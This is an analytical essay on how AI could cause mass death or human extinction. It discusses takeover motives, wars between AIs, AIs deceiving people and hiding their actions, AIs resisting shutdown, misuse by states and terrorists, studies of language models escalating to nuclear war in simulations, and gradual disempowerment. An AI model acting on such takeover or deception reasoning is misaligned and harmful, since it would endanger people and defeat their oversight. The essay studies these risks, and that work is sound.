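Owning property might also make an AI more dangerous, since it could buy computers or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight. They also argue that rights would at worst delay a war that was going to happen anyway. That is a good answer if their prisoner's dilemma is realistic, but if war was unlikely, the rights could make it more likely. *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests a similar policy but concedes that giving rights to AIs because they show signs of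 misalignment seems risky and would probably be very unpopular.

### Wars between AIs

Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely cause is a conflict between powerful AIs. In a war or an industrial race, a small head start could decide which AI gets almost everything, and an AI could gain that head start by seizing people's farms and power stations.

A simple model of battle, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, shows how much a small advantage can be worth. In his model, a side's strength is proportional to the square of its size. If two AIs with 100 units of machinery each fight to the end, they destroy each other. Suppose one of them first builds another 20 units with electricity taken from people. It wins, and has

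√(120² − 100²) ≈ 66 units

left over. Real wars are less predictable, but an AI that would happily give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive might not give up a sixth of its machinery when doing so could cost it everything.

Even if an AI fought such a war deliberately, the deaths in it could be a means or a side effect. If the AI cut off a country's electricity to power its own factories, and people died because the water pumps stopped, the deaths would be a foreseen side effect, because the factories would run just as well if everyone survived. If a rival AI depended on human engineers and the first AI killed them to cripple the rival, the deaths would be a means.

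Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Several AIs might also avoid war by dividing up the universe, since fighting would destroy things they all wanted. But one commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought the AIs might leave humanity out of the negotiations, and people could then die as a side effect of the agreement. Another pointed out that colonial powers constantly fought one another and still conquered everyone else. But those powers also recruited local allies against their rivals, as Britain and France did in North America, and an AI at war might want human allies for the same reason.

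### Wanting people dead

An AI might kill people because it wanted them dead as an end in itself. Someone could deliberately give it that goal, or it could pick up the goal in training. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could develop goals about humans because they feature so prominently in its training. For example, an AI that had practised war games against human opponents might come to value defeating humans, rather than just winning the games. Language models also learn from a lot of fiction about machines that turn on their makers, and some experiments have produced models that express hostility to people.

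Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely to cause many deaths. He expects that an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the humans alive now. The AI that had learned to value defeating humans might decide that it just liked winning. This argument is plausible but not decisive, since people can reflect on a feud for generations without giving it up. The same reasoning would count against an AI keeping a specific fondness for living humans. Kindness may survive reflection better than hatred, though, because an AI could spare people out of a general respect for what other beings want. Training seems less likely to produce a general wish for other beings to die, because an AI with that wish would make a poor assistant.

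An AI could also become hostile long after training. One critic of Greenblatt's estimates imagines an AI whose high-energy physics experiment overturns its picture of the world. AI researchers call this an ontological crisis. Something similar happens to a person who has devoted his life to a god and then stops believing. His goal no longer refers to anything real, so he has to replace or reinterpret it. In the critic's scenario, the AI responds by trying to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. This particular outcome is improbable, because nothing about the shock makes that goal more likely than countless others. But if an AI's goals can change in this way, its developers could test it thoroughly, correctly conclude that it was harmless, and still be wrong about what it would do years later.

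A hostile AI would not become safer as it grew stronger. In the kill-or-contain inequality, V would be negative, because the AI would regard every living person as a loss. It would therefore not choose to contain people, even if guards and shelters took very few resources. It would also have a reason to look for the last survivors in their bunkers after they had stopped being a threat. Hostility is therefore the motive most likely to lead to extinction if an AI had it, although it is the least likely of the four motives.

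## Could humanity be wiped out by accident?

Unlike an AI that wanted people dead, one that killed them by accident would not look for the last survivors. Michael Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon think this difference largely rules out AI wiping out humanity unintentionally. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), they examined three ways an AI might kill everyone and concluded that none would plausibly succeed unless someone or something was aiming at extinction.

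They meant extinction literally, and so do some of the people who predict it. Soares, who calls extinction the most likely outcome, describes it as "the last human drawing the last breath" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

### What the RAND team found

The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American, they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

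The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. First, strict safeguards would currently prevent an AI from causing a launch. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the team thought this could change if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions or if an AI broke into the systems. Second, even if an AI fired every warhead in all nine nuclear-armed countries, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive. That depends on the size of the arsenals, which were more than five times as large in the mid-1980s.

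The RAND team could not show that an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out either, according to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). An AI would have to complete a long series of difficult steps and then reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that if one piece of such a project is out of place, "the whole thing collapses". He doubted that an AI could do this on purpose, and an AI is even less likely to do it by accident.

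A smaller accident is much easier to imagine. Many virologists suspect that the 1977 flu pandemic began with a laboratory or vaccine-trial accident, because the virus was almost identical to one from around 1950. An AI-run laboratory could make a similar mistake with a deadlier pathogen, which could cause mass death but probably not extinction.

Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make all of Earth uninhabitable for people. Vermeer and his colleagues called this "a true extinction threat", although they were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

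*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. It would need extinction as an objective, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it had died. The last requirement would also limit many accidents, since an AI that killed its own technicians by mistake would soon lose its electricity.

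The team's reasons for requiring an objective differed by scenario. A pandemic would leave survivors, and somebody would have to pursue them. The gases would reach everyone, but producing enough of them would take such a large industrial effort that governments would notice and stop it unless the AI hid it, and hiding it would be deliberate. This second argument works only while people can still stop the AI.

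### The survivor problem

A disaster would have to kill more than 99.99999999% of the world's eight billion people to leave nobody alive. One that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000. A second, equally deadly disaster striking those people at random would leave about 80, and a third would probably leave none.

But the survivors of the first disaster would be more likely than most people to live on remote islands, have large stores of food, or be naturally immune to a disease. The same advantages might protect them again. Killing the last thousand people could therefore be harder than killing the first billion, and an agent that kept changing its methods to reach them would be much more likely to succeed than a disaster that ran its course. This is a good reason to think extinction by weapons would have to be deliberate.

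The argument is weaker when the second disaster differs from the first. In August 2026 Luke Kemp, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, and his colleagues published an analysis of which countries were best placed to avoid a global disaster. Australia came out best, because it is isolated and has plenty of farmland and infrastructure. However, *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*, in the Hindustan Times, points out that a country that survives one type of disaster may be vulnerable to another. Australia might be a good place to survive a nuclear winter, but people escaping extreme heat would do better near the poles.

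Vermeer and his colleagues also acknowledge that a small population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". Suppose 5,000 people survive and their numbers grow by 1% a year. They would need about 530 years to reach a million. If they had a one in a thousand chance of dying out in each of those years, the chance that they would die out before reaching a million would be

1 − 0.999⁵³⁰ ≈ 41%

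With a yearly chance of one in ten thousand, it would be about 5%. Nobody knows which figure is more realistic. Small bands of humans survived several ice ages, which favours the lower figure, but they knew how to live without shops or electricity.

The possibility of accidental extinction is hard to reconcile with the claim that extinction must be intended. An AI might kill almost everyone to seize power and then ignore the few thousand survivors. If a volcanic eruption ruined their descendants' harvests two centuries later, they might all starve. The AI would have killed most people deliberately without intending humanity's extinction.

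### Taking control first

Critics of the RAND study object that an AI could start by killing only enough people to make the rest surrender. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's roughly nine million inhabitants. Once an AI had gained control of the world this way, the critics argue, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it liked.

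The Dutch example leaves out the soldiers and civilians who died elsewhere in the invasion, but the total was still well under 0.1% of the population. The occupation that followed also supports the critics. The Germans and their collaborators deported most of the country's roughly 140,000 Jews, and about 102,000 Jews from the Netherlands were murdered, far more people than the Germans had killed to win control.

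If an AI had taken over, most of the obstacles in the RAND study would matter much less. The AI would not need to hide its factories, and it could spend decades building robots before it harmed anyone else. This is a good reply to the claim that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but it doesn't address the claim that extinction would have to be deliberate, because the critics argue only that an AI could cause it deliberately. Their argument does imply, however, that people who could not stop an AI from killing them on purpose could not stop it from killing them by accident either.

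The critics also complain that Vermeer and his colleagues give no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. That is true, but nobody can test a warning about a method that nobody has described. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety worker who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove scientific claims. Vermeer has since called extinction forecasts "better understood as prophecies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), because they all rest on critical assumptions that nobody can test. The critics' objection would be more persuasive if they named something specific that the study left out, such as industrial expansion.

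### Losing the habitat everywhere

The asteroid that struck Earth 66 million years ago wiped out every dinosaur except the ancestors of today's birds. Dinosaurs were numerous and lived on every continent, but killing them did not require hunting them down. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, notes that some past cataclysms might wipe out humans if they happened today. Being numerous and widespread protects a species only if the disaster leaves it somewhere to live.

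An AI-run industrial expansion might kill everyone by accident through waste heat. After about a dozen doublings of today's energy use, waste heat alone could warm the planet by some 35 °C, before counting climate feedbacks. Vermeer and his colleagues accept that enough warming from greenhouse gases could kill everyone, and the same warming from machines would be just as deadly. They rule out an accident with the gases because people would notice it and intervene. If an AI had already taken over, people could notice the heat and still be unable to stop it.

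Such an AI would still need control over physical systems and the ability to run without human maintainers. But it would not need extinction as a goal, and it would no longer need to deceive anyone. The RAND conclusion may therefore hold for the three scenarios the team examined but not for every way an AI could cause extinction.

People might survive for a while in sealed shelters, but keeping a shelter habitable is difficult. In 1991 eight volunteers sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona with its own farm and miniature rainforest. Over the next 16 months, the oxygen in the air fell from about 21% to about 14%, and the managers had to pump more in. An underground town on an overheated planet could not count on outside help. It would have to make its own spare parts and keep itself cool for as long as the heat lasted. If it failed, the people there could die even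 if the AI never looked for them.

This would count as an accident only in a loose sense. An AI that could run industry across the planet would presumably know that people cannot live in extreme heat, so their deaths would be a foreseen side effect. The expansion might also stop early or move into space, and some people might then survive.

An unforeseen extinction is harder to imagine, but an industry can damage the whole planet without expecting to. Around 1930, chemists developed refrigerants that were much safer to handle than the old ones. Nobody realised until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1987, governments agreed to restrict them. NASA scientists later calculated that if production had kept growing, two-thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

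People discovered their accidental damage to the ozone layer by studying the atmosphere, and they corrected it because they needed the layer. An AI whose machines could work without an ozone layer might never check for such damage. If it did discover the damage and carried on, any later deaths would be a foreseen side effect, even though the original damage was accidental.

### What has to fail before everyone dies

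*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines the barriers between a dangerous AI and a permanent catastrophe. In one example, developers fail to give an AI the right goals, tests miss the danger, and restrictions on what the AI can do are too weak. Regulators then fail to prevent its use, and nobody stops it in time. Even then, the catastrophe leads to extinction only if efforts to preserve human life also fail. This sequence is not inevitable, and a person who used an obedient AI as a weapon would bypass some of the barriers.

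They argue that anyone predicting extinction must explain why intervention, biological survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail. The table applies those four conditions to a pandemic and to an industrial expansion run by an AI that has already taken over.

| What must fail | Pandemic | Industrial expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Quarantines and vaccines do not stop the disease | People cannot switch off the machines |
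| Biological survival | The disease reaches even isolated groups and kills them | Heat or lost farmland affects every region |
| Adaptation | Survivors cannot feed themselves, although the land is still usable | People cannot live in sealed shelters |
| Preservation | The remaining groups are too small or scattered to last | The shelters eventually break down |

In the pandemic scenario, survival and adaptation are strong barriers because the disease does not ruin the land and people can avoid one another. In the expansion scenario, one cause could defeat all four barriers. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards may fail together if they depend on the same infrastructure. If a single AI ran the power grid, emergency communications and vaccine factories, people who lost control of it could lose all three at once.

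Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate how likely any of this is, but they give a formula for the chance of a permanent catastrophe. Applied only to extinction, it becomes

P(extinction following a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

where Q is the chance that humanity survives the catastrophe. In a forecasting study described in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a group of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts gave a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 18%, so on these numbers humanity would survive roughly four out of five such catastrophes.

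That average could hide large differences between scenarios. Q might be close to 1 for an accidental pandemic and close to 0 for an expansion that made the whole planet uninhabitable. The arguments so far suggest that mass death does not require an intention to kill, while extinction by nuclear weapons or pathogens probably does, unless an unrelated disaster later kills the survivors. Extinction through habitat loss does not require anyone to want people dead, but it does require an AI that people can no longer stop. An AI would probably have to seize the power to resist human control deliberately, even if the deaths that followed were a side effect.

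## Could people use AI to kill on this scale?

An AI that obeyed orders would not have to seize power to kill many people, because the people giving the orders might already have enough. They could be a government, a company or a few terrorists. AI could help any of them by acting faster than people can, supplying expertise they lack, and doing work that would otherwise require accomplices.

Critch and Tsimerman tell one story each about states, institutions and individuals. In the story about states, governments fight a war with automated drone fleets. In the story about institutions, robotics companies end up fighting their own governments. One company releases a lethal pathogen everywhere and keeps the vaccine for its staff, hoping to trade it for their safety. The bargaining fails and most people die. In the story about individuals, terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in a detailed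 simulation until they have fixed everything that goes wrong, then carry it out.

Only these terrorists want everyone dead. The governments want to defend their territory, and the company wants to keep its staff safe, although it is willing to kill almost everyone else to do it. If the stories are a fair guide, counting only the people who want to end humanity would miss most of the people who might do it.

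### States

States have the most destructive weapons, and AI could let their leaders use them with less help from other people. In March 1945, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own bridges, factories and power stations. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and many local officials and commanders stalled or disobeyed, and much of the infrastructure survived, whereas machines that followed orders would have destroyed it.

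People's reluctance to kill is often a weak protection, though. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland told his roughly 500 men they could opt out of shooting the Jews of Józefów. About a dozen did at first, and the battalion murdered around 1,500 people that day. Soldiers are probably most likely to refuse an order that would also kill their own families, so replacing them with machines would matter most for killing on the largest scale.

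No government is known to have wanted to kill everyone, which would include its own leaders. The more realistic danger is a war that grows beyond what anyone intended. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin ranks war as the biggest threat from people misusing very advanced AI, because the route from war to mass death is clear and has precedents. Martin acknowledges that this ranking rests on intuition.

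AI could make such a war more likely by leaving people less time to think. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. A system that automatically launched missiles in response to such a warning would have started a nuclear war.

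Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). China took this position publicly with the United States in November 2024. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks), the security analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call that a valuable first step. They add that the Pentagon is concentrating its use of AI on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and that nuclear operations are not a priority.

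These promises cover the decision to launch but not the information used to make it. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* uses government documents and contracts to argue that the American military is adding AI to systems that predict an enemy's launch and help prevent it. A president with the final say could still order an attack because an AI had wrongly predicted an enemy launch.

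### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. The study simulated eight imaginary countries for 14 days, with the same model running all eight. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals to nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each.

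In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without safety training. That version once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." Escalation was also hard to predict, and in some runs the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn. All these models are now obsolete, but later experiments found some of the same problems.

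In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders announced an action and secretly chose their real one, from a list that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of games, at least one side reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use (using nuclear weapons on the battlefield). Some of the higher levels are threats, so this figure may overstate how often a model actually used a weapon. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

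Three of the games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and simulated accidents caused it in the other two. Payne had programmed the simulation to occasionally replace a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a misunderstanding or a technical failure. GPT-5.2 had chosen a campaign of limited nuclear strikes in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other, and the program turned both into all-out war. The accidents were so disastrous because GPT-5.2 had already escalated almost as far as it could. A real leader in its position might have intended to kill some soldiers but killed most of a country's population as a side effect.

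Deadlines also changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem cautious.

Payne's games are a poor guide to how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear attack. The countries were fictional, the leaders had assigned traits such as a taste for risk, and in some scenarios the aggressor was told that its opportunity might not come again. The models may also have treated the crisis as a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several of nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

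Jensen and colleagues got much lower figures when they asked models for advice on a single decision. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, with real countries in the leading role, and asked each question five times. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference. A long contest against an opponent probably makes models more aggressive than a single question does.

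Their most worrying result is that, for 24% of the crisis questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or attack on some attempts and something milder on others. An official who asked only once would not discover this inconsistency.

Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that chatbots already advise human strategists. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise predicts that AI will matter mainly by influencing how people think about escalation. The experiments give this worry some support, since an AI adviser whose recommendation depends on a deadline, or on which of five attempts an official happens to see, could help push a leader into a war nobody wanted.

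### Companies and cults

Most companies have little to gain from killing people, because the dead would include their customers and suppliers. The company in Critch and Tsimerman's story could survive without them because its robots run their own mines and factories, and no company today is close to that. It also hides its weapons programme by having robots build and run the laboratory. Without them, it would have needed dozens of scientists, any of whom might have gone to the police.

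Suppose that each person who knows about a plot has a 2% chance of reporting it. If *n* people know, the chance that nobody does so is

0.98ⁿ

If each person involved in a plot had a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance of it staying secret would be about 90% with five people, 36% with 50, and 0.004% with 500. An AI that replaced most of the staff could therefore make a plot much easier to keep secret. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but members of a close-knit group do not.

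Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and a lot of money, kept its weapons programmes going for years even though it had around 10,000 members in Japan. It sprayed what it hoped were botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but killed nobody. The anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The cult's attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Police raided its buildings two days after the subway attack.

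A capable AI would probably have helped Aum most with expertise, since it might have spotted some of the cult's mistakes. It would have helped less with the manual work unless the cult also had laboratory robots. Even Aum does not seem to have wanted everyone dead. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied a world war that his followers would survive.

### How many people want everyone dead?

The philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in 2016 that researchers had written a great deal about dangerous technologies but very little about who would use them to destroy the world. Torres's candidates include religious groups that long for the apocalypse, radical environmentalists, people who think that only the end of life can end suffering, and individuals with a grudge against humanity. Critch and Tsimerman list similar motives and add the wish to show power over everyone else. In their story, such wishes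 spread as people get used to committing atrocities in simulated worlds, but they offer no evidence that this would happen.

Some people say they want death on this scale. One of the two students who attacked Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 had written in his journal that nobody should survive. They killed 13 people, and the large bombs they had planted failed to explode. In May 2025, Guy Bartkus, who objected to people being brought into existence without their consent, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four others. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives.

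Bartkus objected to human life in general but attacked one building. His case shows that someone with such views may turn to AI for help, but the AI may not have made much difference, since people built car bombs long before chatbots existed.

Nobody knows how many people would kill everyone if they could. Suppose it is one in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide. If each had a one in a million chance of succeeding in any given year, the risk would be about 0.08% a year. If AI raised each person's chance to one in ten thousand, the risk would be about 8% a year. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rare motive could become important if the means became common. They also assume high chances of success, given that the killers would still have to reach the most isolated survivors.

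### Welcoming a successor

People who would be content for AI to replace humanity are easily confused with people who would kill for it. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's children and was untroubled by the idea that they would take over. In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI will inevitably succeed humans and that people should prepare for this instead of fearing it. Neither proposed killing anyone. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which Critch and Tsimerman mention as a group that wants humans to die out, asks people to stop having children and does not advocate violence.

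One difference between the two groups is whether they would be satisfied if AI flourished and everyone alive today also lived out a normal life. Moravec and Sutton could accept that outcome, but it would not satisfy a terrorist who wanted AI to have a "fresh start" without humans, which is one of the motives on Critch and Tsimerman's list.

People who welcome AI as humanity's successor could still make mass death more likely without wanting it. An engineer who thought that AI deserved to inherit the world might put less effort into keeping it under control, or decline to switch it off. If the AI then killed people, the engineer would have risked their lives without intending their deaths.

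### Can AI help a novice to make a virus?

Small groups would have to rely on weapons they could make cheaply, and a pathogen is the usual example. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

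All the participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The people with AI did get further on average. They did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and chemicals to use, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

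So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and split the project into separate tasks. But it tested beginners with four hours of training in using AI, and a trained biologist would be better at asking the right questions and spotting bad answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced AI could do, and note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors. The trial is reasonable evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist,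 but much weaker evidence about today's models or about people like Aum's scientists.

Developers were more cautious about some of the same models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education to make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way in August 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice to cause severe biological harm. These judgements are compatible with the trial, because it was too small to show that nobody would succeed, and a developer that waited for proof would not add safeguards until somebody had.

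## Could humanity dwindle without anyone deciding it?

Most people who use AI want to do ordinary things like run a business, win an election or answer email, and don't want to hurt anyone. Some researchers think their choices could still add up to the loss of most of humanity, even if each one seemed reasonable to the person making it. An automated economy might gradually take over the land and energy that people need to survive, or people might have too few children to replace themselves.

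### The production web

Critch and Russell tell a story of the first kind. It begins with "management assistants", programs that read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Another company adapts it to write software, including better versions of itself, and within a few years machines can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. At this stage most people are better off. Goods are cheap, and some workers who lose their jobs get enough severance pay to retire on.

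Companies that keep human staff on principle can't match their rivals' prices, so they automate or close. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they can make everything they need among themselves. Critch and Russell call this group a production web. Its members pursue a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which they learned by imitating human executives.

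Auditors can't work out how the companies make so much so cheaply, and even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies' factories for basic needs. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. At best, people manage to shut them down and face decades of hardship, possibly including famine. At worst, people end up at war with the companies or die before they can agree on a plan.

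Critch and Russell compare this dependence to the way some ants depend on acacia trees for food. Some of these ant species eventually lose the ability to digest anything else and spend their lives protecting the trees. In the story, people become dependent because AI is useful, because competition rewards companies for handing control to it, and because nobody can agree on when to slow down. The companies lose their commercial reason to look after people only once they no longer need human workers and customers.

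The three resources in the story would not run out at the same time. Burning every plant on Earth would use only about 0.1% of the oxygen in the atmosphere, so people would run out of food long before they had trouble breathing. The trouble would much more plausibly start with farmland.

### When solar panels pay better than wheat

In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide, people lose their farmland to machines and don't have enough votes to stop it. People make friends with humanoid robots, and a growing number of governments grant the robots legal rights. In 2030 fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons and promise to give their earnings to charity. They soon produce and buy most of the world's goods, and they outnumber human voters. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other machinery becomes more profitable than growing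 food. People protest, but they have little money and few votes, and most of them starve within a few years.

Part of this story is already true. American solar developers often pay farmers around $1,000 a year to rent an acre, while cropland rents for about $160. Farms survive because demand for electricity is limited and panels can meet much of it from a small area, but in the story the machines' demand keeps growing.

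Critch and Tsimerman wrote this story to show how everyone could die without anyone intending it, but it still includes some intentional killing. When protesters turn violent, the robots kill them "as pests". Those killings are a means to an end if the protesters could otherwise have saved the farms, although the famine itself is a side effect.

### When does losing influence become fatal?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, call the general process gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, the systems no longer need people, and people have less power to steer them. A government that no longer needs its citizens'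 labour has less reason to represent them. It might also use AI to influence what they believe, which would make it harder for them to organise.

Oil-rich countries give some idea of what happens when a government can pay its bills without taxing its people's work. Equatorial Guinea became rich from oil in the 1990s under a dictator, and most of its people stayed poor. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it used the money for pensions and public services. This suggests a government can remain good to people it doesn't need for revenue, at least if they firmly control it beforehand. But Norway still needed its people to staff its hospitals and its army.

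Kulveit and colleagues say the process could plausibly end in extinction, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish more sharply between disempowerment and extinction, and point out that people could depend on AI without being disempowered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long.

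Several accounts cover only briefly the step that would kill people. The flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) goes from losing jobs to being unable to afford basic needs. *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* similarly describes a scenario in which people are so powerless that they have very little control over the resources they need to survive. But people, unlike horses, often have other means of support, so joblessness would kill them only if that support also failed or became too small to pay for food.

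We can make a rough estimate of this using land rents. The world has about half an acre of cropland per person. At a rent of $1,000 an acre per year, that half acre would cost $500 a year, almost half the income of someone living on $3 a day, and about 800 million people live on less. If competition from machines pushed the rent up to $10,000 an acre, the same half acre would cost $5,000 a year, more than most people's income. People who had lost their influence would die if machines could outbid them for the means of growing food and nobody with power reserved a share for them.

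Something similar happened in Bengal in 1943, when around three million people died in a famine. The economist Amartya Sen calculated that more food was available than in 1941, when there had been no famine. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages didn't keep up. Some historians think Sen underestimated the shortage, but most accept that prices made the famine much deadlier. Bengal was under British colonial rule, and Sen also observed that famines don't happen in working democracies with a free press, because governments that face elections step in.

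If machines priced people out of food, the poorest would die first. People who owned farmland could keep growing food on it, or rent it out and live very well. This pathway therefore leads more directly to mass death than to extinction. Everyone would die only if the owners also lost their property, or if the land, water and climate they depend on were ruined.

### Ownership, votes and warnings

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts that everyone would lose out. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people would stop earning wages, but says some would still own the companies, data centres and robots. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to these owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition between easily copied AIs might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. He expects a small number of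 people to become extremely powerful, which would be bad for everyone else but is different from humanity losing control.

In a comment, *Also very rough response*, Kulveit answered that owning things would protect people only as long as the state enforced their property rights. Davidson objected that property already depends entirely on the state. Another commenter replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses her savings can go on earning, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If nobody could earn a living, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. This is a good reply because it shows how a single bad law or a collapsed government could become deadly if nobody earned wages.

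They also disagreed about whether formal power would still mean anything. Kulveit cited the British tax authority, which still collects money in His Majesty's name, although the King has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. A commenter replied that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and James II was overthrown. On this reading, the history of monarchy looks less like a slow drift than a violent AI takeover followed by surrenders in other countries.

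Davidson's other main argument is that well-aligned AIs would warn people. A president or chief executive with a truthful superintelligent adviser would hear that current policies were leading to disaster. Only a few countries and companies would have to cooperate to avert it, and their leaders would badly want to keep control. He also thinks people would have time to understand a gradual problem and respond. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

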